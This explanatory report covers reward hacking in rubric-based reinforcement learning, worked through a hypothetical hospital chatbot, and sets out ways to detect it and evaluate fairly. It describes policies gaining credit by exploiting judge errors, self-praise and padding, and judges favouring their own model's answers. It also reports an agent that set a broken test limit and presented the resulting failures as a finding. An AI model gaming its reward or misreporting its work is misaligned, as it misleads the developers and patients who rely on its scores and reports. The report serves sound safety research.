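To see what the policy learned, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at the later one but not the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

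exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the hospital's judge newly credits all ten points of the warfarin rubric, but the panel finds everything except the question about the dose, which is worth two points. The exploitation rate is then 2/10, or 20%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
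| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy had newly gained. The rejection rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The rate can rise even when the policy learns nothing, because a judge that credits a borderline criterion at random will keep producing new credits for it. It can also rise because the policy has already learned the criteria it can honestly meet, so that mostly false credits remain to be gained. The panel's own score is therefore useful alongside the rate. In the same medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was down to 0.360 at step 450, so the policy improved and then lost some of the improvement, while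 the training judge's score kept rising.

The pattern is similar on HealthBench. On 1,000 of its conversations, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores imply about 20%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, therefore peaked 0.026 lower, which is more than the 0.016 it lost after its peak.

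In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also scored its answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. On HealthBench's hard questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

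### What judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had GPT-5.4 explain each one, then grouped the explanations into three types. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | Advises against ibuprofen and explains the risk of bleeding | Advises against ibuprofen but gives no reason |
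| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | Asks what dose of warfarin she takes | "The risk depends on your dose" |
| Something related counts as the exact point | 29.4% | Recommends a clotting test within a week | Recommends "regular check-ups" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if every part of it was met, so repeating those instructions is unlikely to help much. Splitting a compound criterion into two may work better, since the judge then has to give a verdict on each part.

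*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on what the answer contains. It took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer small judge, in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. Some of the remaining credits could be correct if GPT-5.5 missed a relevant phrase, but probably not most of them.

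In one proposed remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. Policies trained this way scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on HealthBench's hard questions. The method also revises the rubrics and adds a separate question-answering reward, so the evidence check may account for only part of the gain.

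### How far to trust the panel

The panel's three members are language models and could share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 expert labels in each field, using macro-F1. In medicine, the three members scored 79.7 to 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

By that test, the panel is no more accurate than the strong training judge. It rejects 15% to 21% of GPT-OSS-120B's new medical credits, and we can't tell how many of those rejections are right. Requiring all three members to agree makes the rate more conservative but doesn't correct errors they share. The rise from 39% to 65% for GPT-4o-mini is more convincing, because panel errors could produce it only if the panel became less accurate as training went on. The expert labels cover older models' answers to different questions, so they are only a rough guide to the panel's accuracy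 here.

### When the rubric leaves things out

With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, judge error was fairly low and stable. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the trained medical policy was better than the original model. The three panel models compared the two models' answers, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

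The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on particular qualities without seeing the rubric. The last column gives the change on HealthBench questions, which the researchers tested separately.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
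| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

In the comparison without a rubric, judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. The factual score also depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters against 2,086), so some of the fall in factual correctness comes from the policy making more claims, rather than less reliable ones. The additional false claims are still bad for a patient, who may act on any of them.

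The same policy's HealthBench score rose from about 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly worse overall. A rising HealthBench score can therefore show that a policy covers more of the points physicians listed, but not that physicians would prefer its answers.

A stronger training judge reduced the loss in quality. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science with the stronger judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

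### Why a policy learns to add more

Rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Of the total weight, 90.2% rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to leave out. All ten points in the hospital's original warfarin rubric reward inclusion too. The HealthBench physicians' rubrics were better balanced, but 76.1% of their weight still rewarded inclusion.

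Yang and colleagues reproduce an extreme example from RubricHub, a rubric with 16 criteria for a question that takes one sentence to answer. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. To earn full marks, an answer must be brief but also use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice, include a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and give a numbered list of anatomical factors.

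In the medical run with the stronger judge, the weighted share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterwards, while its share of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case, in which the hospital's chatbot learned to end every answer with advice to consult a pharmacist.

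These figures show that longer answers, more claims and more satisfied criteria occurred together, but not that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the loss of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran each configuration only once. A test of the cause would have to change the share of weight on errors and omissions while keeping everything else the same.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to such a test. The researchers repeated their main training runs with three random seeds. Before training, they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

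| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 |
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 |

An answer could leave out its most important advice, mention one more item, and score about six points higher. The hospital could run this test on its own rubric in an afternoon, before spending anything on training.

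The same experiments suggest that length is a symptom rather than the main cause. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness, whereas grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Gaps in the rubric may explain some of the rest. In creative writing and general dialogue, two judges without a rubric both preferred the trained policies, so rubric training does not always make answers worse.

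### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a panel at every checkpoint takes a lot of resources. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs fewer, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They expect a policy that has learned the rubric's criteria to write much the same answer whether or not it is given the rubric.

To measure the gap, the developers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate the average log probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in view and once without it:

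gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.4. If further training raises the first average to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap close to zero means the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write when given the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or very near the end of every run. A developer watching only the training judge's score would never have stopped the GPT-4o-mini runs. The gap tracked the panel's score because answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout. In medicine, the untrained model already scored 0.75 with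 the panel when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't.

The gap can't detect what the rubric omits, however, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the gap kept improving until late in training, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model. A good reading therefore shows that the model is still learning to satisfy the rubric, which is useful only if the rubric covers what makes an answer good.

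### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has or when the policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by planting the quirk themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a fixed bonus to a judge's normal score:

reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

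The features that earned a bonus were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Self-praise is a realistic choice because earlier rubric training had produced answers that misled the judge by stating that they were relevant. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the format on HealthBench.

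| Planted feature, HealthBench runs | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so only self-praise left the model clearly worse than before training. Self-praise also took by far the longest to appear, so a 200-step pilot run would have revealed only the two milder problems.

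The timing seems to depend on whether the feature already accompanies good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio was 1.02 for blessings, meaning almost no association, and 0.57 for self-praise, meaning successful answers contained it less often. Training on the normal score therefore discourages self-praise at first, and the policy takes longer to learn that it is rewarded. The pattern across all six runs is similar but not perfect.

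How fast a trick spreads afterwards depends on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the special format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%, and the format spread much more slowly than the others.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, because the researchers counted an answer as successful if its normal score was above 0.5. Real quirks are probably smaller and overlap with each other. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same general pattern, but all the runs used one small model.

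Because the step where hacking began is known for each run, the runs can be used to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs, which included the answers and total scores but no information about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed and searched for the step where the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs, probably because a single cheerful or self-satisfied answer looks harmless. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

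### Negative criteria

If a rubric rewards answers for including too much, the obvious fix is to add criteria that deduct points. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this while training a model to write research reports with citations. At each step, a language model read several answers to the same question and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful content that the rubric had missed, while others penalised tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

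Average scores across three benchmarks were up to two points higher after training with the updated rubrics than with the initial rubrics alone, and the difference grew over time. This supports updating the rubrics, but it provides little evidence about the effect of negative criteria, because the initial rubrics lacked both kinds of new criteria.

Under GRPO, a penalty has no effect once it applies to every answer in the group, just like the credit for boxing a diagnosis in *RSIMed*. Developers therefore have to add a negative criterion while the model still gives some answers without the trick it penalizes.

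Shao and colleagues dropped any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those whose scores varied most. This reduces the amount of judging, but it also removes a penalty once it has eliminated a trick, because all the answers then score the same on it. The trick could then return until the language model detected it again. For known dangers, such as recommending naproxen to someone on warfarin, the hospital should keep the penalty permanently.

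### Rubrics that change during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from the model being trained with answers from an earlier version of it. For each question, o3-mini examined eight such pairs and turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria. All the new criteria had positive weights, though some rewarded restraint, such as avoiding needless detail.

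Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately on expert science and maths questions and on general questions. The table gives the rubric score on held-out expert questions and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Rubric used in training | Expert questions | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
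| Fixed, written by people | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus general requirements | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Updated, compared with the starting model | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Updated, compared with the previous policy | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

On the expert questions, updating the human-written rubric raised the score by about two points. This gain is small but credible, because the test rubrics contained only human-written criteria and a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers. The large gains on AlpacaEval mostly disappear after adjusting for length. The fixed rubric raised the unadjusted win rate by 16 points but didn't raise the adjusted rate. Adding a fixed list of general requirements did about as well on the adjusted measure as one of the two updated versions.

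Updating a rubric can improve it, but these results don't show that updating stops reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that updated rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so new criteria come too late to prevent the first use of a trick. It argues for looking for weaknesses before training starts.

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method, leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The same reduced rubric applies to all the answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable, but the same shortcut no longer earns the policy points every time. With half the criteria removed, Qwen3-8B's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench's hard questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, as scored by the stronger judge.

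The medical gain is less impressive than it looks. The ordinary run had already reached 31.2% at its peak, so stopping it there would have given a better policy. Scores also vary a lot between runs by chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria gave 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary run. The science result is larger and more promising, but it also comes from a single run.

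### Finding the cause

None of these remedies replaces reading the answers. It would be sensible for the hospital to run the deletion test before training, save checkpoints often, and have the panel re-score a few hundred answers at each checkpoint. Physicians should also compare some old and new answers without seeing the rubric, since models that penalize long answers may not reward what matters most to physicians.

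| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the panel's stalls or falls | Judge error | Calculate the exploitation rate and read the credits that the whole panel rejects |
| A criterion keeps its credit after someone deletes the relevant passage | The judge accepts the topic or an implication instead of the content | Split compound criteria, require a quotation as evidence and repeat the deletion test |
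| The panel prefers the new policy with the rubric, but physicians prefer the old one without it | Rubric omission | Ask the physicians for their reasons and look for them in the rubric |
| Answers double or triple in length | Most of the weight rewards inclusion | Add up the weight on errors and unwanted content, and count false claims per answer |
| Removing the key advice barely lowers the reward | Easy criteria make up for critical ones | Group the critical criteria and repeat the edit |
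| The same phrase or layout spreads across unrelated answers | A quirk of the judge | Remove the phrase and see whether the score falls |
| The self-internalisation gap stops improving while the training score rises | The policy is learning the judge's errors | Have the panel re-score the checkpoints around the gap's peak |

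## Using a reward model to measure the fine-tuned model

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its chatbot and must decide whether to give patients the new version. A scorer that worked well in training can still be a poor metric, so the hospital may not be able to rely on the easiest test, which is to compare its existing scorer's average scores for the old and new answers.

### What a metric has to do

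During GRPO training, the reward model only has to put several answers to the same question in roughly the right order, and random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of updates. When it is used as a metric, it has to rank whole systems. Gehrmann notes that machine translation researchers test ranking outputs and ranking systems separately, because a metric that does the first well doesn't always do the second well.

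For example, suppose the new chatbot's answer is better than the old one's on 60% of questions. One judge picks the better answer 70% of the time and makes its mistakes at random, so it picks the new chatbot's answer in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Another judge picks the better answer 85% of the time, but all its mistakes favour the old chatbot, perhaps because the old answers are shorter. It picks the new chatbot's answer in only 60 − 15 = 45% of comparisons. The second judge is more accurate but ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order, and testing more questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. The first judge gets the order right, though it takes about 600 questions to bring the margin of error down to four percentage points.

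A metric also needs to be calibrated, meaning that a given difference in score stands for the same difference in quality everywhere. Suppose the hospital tests 50 questions about dosing and 50 about general wellness, and its scorer uses a wide range of scores for wellness but a narrow one for dosing. If the new chatbot gains 1.0 on wellness and loses 0.2 on dosing, its average rises by 0.4, even if the loss of 0.2 means some doses are now dangerous. GRPO largely avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of scores within each question. Gehrmann points out that evaluation metrics are often badly calibrated, and that benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* don't test reward models for calibration.

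Human grading can give a score that is clear without interpretation, unlike a reward model's average of, say, 1.7. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and the top score later reached 15.8%.

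Finally, a metric has to stay valid for answers that training has optimised. A training signal can also lose validity on these answers, but developers can stop the run or retrain the reward model once they notice over-optimisation. To notice it, they need another measure that is still valid.

### Small metrics against large judges

The largest available judge isn't always the best metric. Gehrmann tested this first on translation, using a benchmark where the task is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher. Its developers had found that large models struggled with the harder pairs. They called for more sophisticated methods but hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters. The table compares its pairwise accuracy on the harder pairs, in percent, with that of the two best language models.

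| Scorer | English to Chinese | English to German | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 86 | 68 | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 61 | 77 | 71 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 79 | 69 | 76 | 62 |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations into Chinese and German, though Aya Expanse, an open multilingual model, scored a point higher than CometKiwi on translations into German. On translations into English, CometKiwi lost to GPT-4o by 12 and 18 points. Gehrmann concludes that the sophisticated methods already existed. The evidence for that is weak, because the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 pairs per direction, and a six-point lead on 100 pairs could easily be chance. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but it is still surprising that a metric as small as CometKiwi came close to it.

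Gehrmann's other experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human ratings of summaries in several languages. The judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the same instructions as the human raters and had to decide whether the source article supported a summary. A dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE's own labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for the best judge.

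The labels may explain that gap as much as the judges do. The human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the best judge matched the human label 73.9% of the time, about as often as another rater would. The dedicated model had been trained on ratings from similar raters and could have learned their habits, including any mistaken ones. Gehrmann accepts that flaws in the labels might explain the result, and concludes only that it's unclear whether judges now perform as well as dedicated models on this task. A developer whose field already has a small dedicated metric should include it in the local test, since it costs almost nothing to run.

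### Checking against professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares an automated grader with professionals. The researchers collected work tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared finished pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers then trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

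Five points sounds like a small difference, but the gap in accuracy is probably larger. Under the simple assumptions used earlier for expert disagreement, 71% agreement means that each expert picks the better piece of work about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time picks it only about 75% of the time. So the grader is wrong on 25% of comparisons and an expert on 18%. (This ignores ties, which GDPval allows.)

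The extra mistakes matter more if they favour one model. The experts in GDPval liked Claude Opus 4.1 particularly for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. A grader that gave layout slightly too little weight could therefore reverse the order of the two, however many tasks it graded. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

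The research group Epoch AI has graded models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, with about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items.

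They count work at that level as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. An average rubric score can therefore look respectable when none of the work is usable, so the hospital should also report the share of answers that physicians would accept. The test setup can also distort results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

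*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October, the two leading models were three points apart on the index but tied in the hand grading. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, since there were so few tasks. But models that tie on general benchmarks can still perform differently on a particular organisation's work.

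Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters when a developer chooses a judge for the final evaluation.

### Why training and evaluation need different scorers

Gehrmann argues that people who build metrics and people who build reward models should share their methods. Fewer than 10% of the citations in the papers he sampled crossed between the two fields, so researchers in each keep rediscovering the other's results. Both fields need clear definitions of quality, skilled raters, rules for handling ties and tests of calibration. He also wants developers to test new metrics and reward models on benchmarks from both fields.

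However, he opposes merging the two fields, mainly because of Goodhart's law. If everyone trained and evaluated models with the same few scorers, the models would adapt to those scorers' quirks and no independent measure would reveal it. Reward models also often encode one organisation's policies, such as when to refuse a request, so their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

After fine-tuning, a scorer that makes different mistakes from the one used in training may measure the improvement better, even if it is slightly less accurate. Before training, it makes sense to evaluate with the most accurate scorer available, but if that scorer is also used for training, the policy has thousands of updates in which to exploit its mistakes.

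Suppose training raises the hospital's average score by 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from better medicine and 0.4 from exploiting the judge's errors. The same judge would measure a gain of 1.0. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's would measure the true gain of 0.6. A second judge whose errors are about as large as the first's, and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, would measure roughly 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A second judge therefore removes only the part of the exploited error that the two judges don't share.

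Judges from different companies can make many of the same errors. On the SEAHORSE summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time. Each judge in that experiment disagreed with the human labels on between 26% and 30% of summaries. If those disagreements had been independent, two judges would have agreed only about 60% of the time. So GPT-5 and Gemini must have disagreed with the human labels mostly on the same summaries. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but it would be unwise to treat the two models' verdicts as independent.

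A judge from the same family as the policy is also prone to self-preference. One explanation, from a comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, is that a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, right or wrong, so the judge is more likely to mark its copy's answer as correct. This would happen even if the judge couldn't recognise its own style, so removing the models' names wouldn't prevent it.

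Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. The bias isn't universal, though, since judges on the Chinese legal pairs picked their own answers less often than those answers were labeled better. The hospital can measure the bias on its own questions by checking whether a judge prefers answers from its own model family more often than the physicians do.

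A new judge that uses the same rubric will miss the same omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel missed omissions in this way until the researchers removed the rubric. Many published results have at least one of these overlaps, including the HealthBench gains in Gunjal and colleagues' study, so the size of the reported improvements is uncertain.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

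Even an independent judge makes mistakes, but developers can correct its average score for these mistakes if they know how often each kind occurs. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that mark each answer as acceptable or not.

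The correction needs two numbers, which come from answers that physicians have also marked. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate is then

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true pass rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

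Suppose the hospital's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 60% of the old chatbot's answers and 78% of the new one's.

- Old chatbot: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50
- New chatbot: (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.80

The raw figures show a gain of 18 points, and the corrected figures show a gain of 30. With the judge's error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

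The corrected figure is also much less certain, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the judge marks 1,000 answers, the raw 78% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. If sensitivity and specificity are each estimated from 100 answers marked by physicians, the margin on the corrected 80% is about 9.4 points. More than two thirds of the uncertainty comes from sensitivity, because most of the new chatbot's answers are good. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind, then using those results to decide whether to label more good or more bad ones.

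The hospital could more simply ignore the judge and have physicians mark 200 randomly chosen answers from the new chatbot. The margin of error on an estimate of 80% would then be only 5.5 points. A judge with error rates like these saves work only if the hospital can measure those rates once and reuse them for many versions of the chatbot.

### Why error rates from before training mislead

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but fine-tuning against a judge changes both.

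This happens even if the policy learns no tricks. Suppose the old chatbot writes 100 bad answers and the judge catches 70. Training repairs 60 of those 70 but none of the 30 that the judge missed, because those were already getting good scores. The judge catches only 10 of the 40 bad answers that remain, so its specificity has fallen from 70% to 25%, even though the chatbot has improved and the judge hasn't changed. If the policy also learns new mistakes that the judge passes, specificity falls further.

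Using a different model as the evaluation judge doesn't avoid this problem to the extent that it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. The table shows the true pass rate implied by the observed 78% at various error rates, if sensitivity stays at 0.9. The old chatbot's true pass rate was 50%.

| Share of the new chatbot's bad answers that the judge passes | New chatbot's true pass rate |
|---|---|
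| 30%, as before training | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 40% |

The same observation could mean that the chatbot improved by 30 points or got worse by 10, and the judge's output alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a reversal like this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

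| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind, and the correction with shared error rates more than doubled this error. This happened because the judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this score, so when the score is low, a small error in the inputs becomes a large error in the result.

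The last row uses a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on the answers of the model under test and uses the judge only for a small adjustment:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

The weight λ is smaller for a worse judge. Suppose physicians accept 42% of 200 answers from the new chatbot, while the judge passes 76% of the same 200 and 78% of all 5,000. In the worst row of the hospital's table, where the judge passes 70% of bad answers, λ is about 0.28 and the estimate is 42 + 0.28 × 2 = 42.6%. By the usual variance formula, the judge's 5,000 verdicts then add about as much precision as 12 more physician labels. With the error rates the judge had on the old chatbot, they would have added as much as nearly 120 labels.

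In the biology test, PPI++ correctly identified which model was better, but it overestimated the difference and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and making a weaker claim if that quality is low or differs between them. This doesn't prevent every error. On mathematics questions, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both showed a definite lead for Qwen, even though the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality didn't clearly differ between them.

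Fiedler compared two unrelated models, Gemma and Qwen, rather than one model before and after training. A fine-tuned chatbot usually resembles its earlier version more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the judge's error rates should be closer together. But unlike Gemma, the hospital's chatbot was trained on a goal very close to getting past a judge, which could push the error rates further apart.

### An evaluation procedure

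The evaluation has to begin before training. The hospital should set aside some questions from its logs and, if it can, more that the rubric writers never saw, from a later month or another clinic. It should also freeze the judge's version and instructions, and write down what result would justify releasing the new chatbot.

It should also compare the new chatbot with the old chatbot given better instructions, because they may achieve the same improvement without training. In GDPval, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly raised its win rate with human graders by five percentage points.

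The evaluation judge should come from a model family that had no part in the training. If the chatbot is a fine-tuned Qwen model and GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, the judge should not be a Qwen or GPT model, or come from any family that labelled preference pairs or wrote answers for the chatbot to imitate. That might leave Claude or Gemini. The judge should compare the old and new answers to each question in both orders, once with the rubric and once with only a general instruction to prefer the more accurate, safe and useful answer. If the new answers win only with the rubric, that is a sign of rubric omission.

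Next, physicians should compare about 200 pairs of old and new answers, mostly chosen at random, without seeing the rubric or knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Removing names may not be enough, because Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts could sometimes recognise a model from its style, such as frequent em dashes, and that one model's answers occasionally included its name. The hospital can ask the physicians afterwards to guess which answers came from the new chatbot. If they are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind. The hospital shouldn't shorten or tidy the answers to hide their origin, because patients will see them unedited.

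The physicians also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they give their own, because a physician who has already read "the new answer is better" is no longer an independent check. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that was randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, though some would have chosen it anyway.

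For each pair, the physicians should say which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The second question takes little extra time. The responses give each chatbot's pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, which are needed for the correction. At the pace of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, three physicians could each compare 200 pairs in under seven hours, not counting the time to mark answers as acceptable. Comparing as many pairs of long reports like those in GDPval would take each reviewer over 200 hours, so a developer evaluating such reports would have to use fewer pairs.

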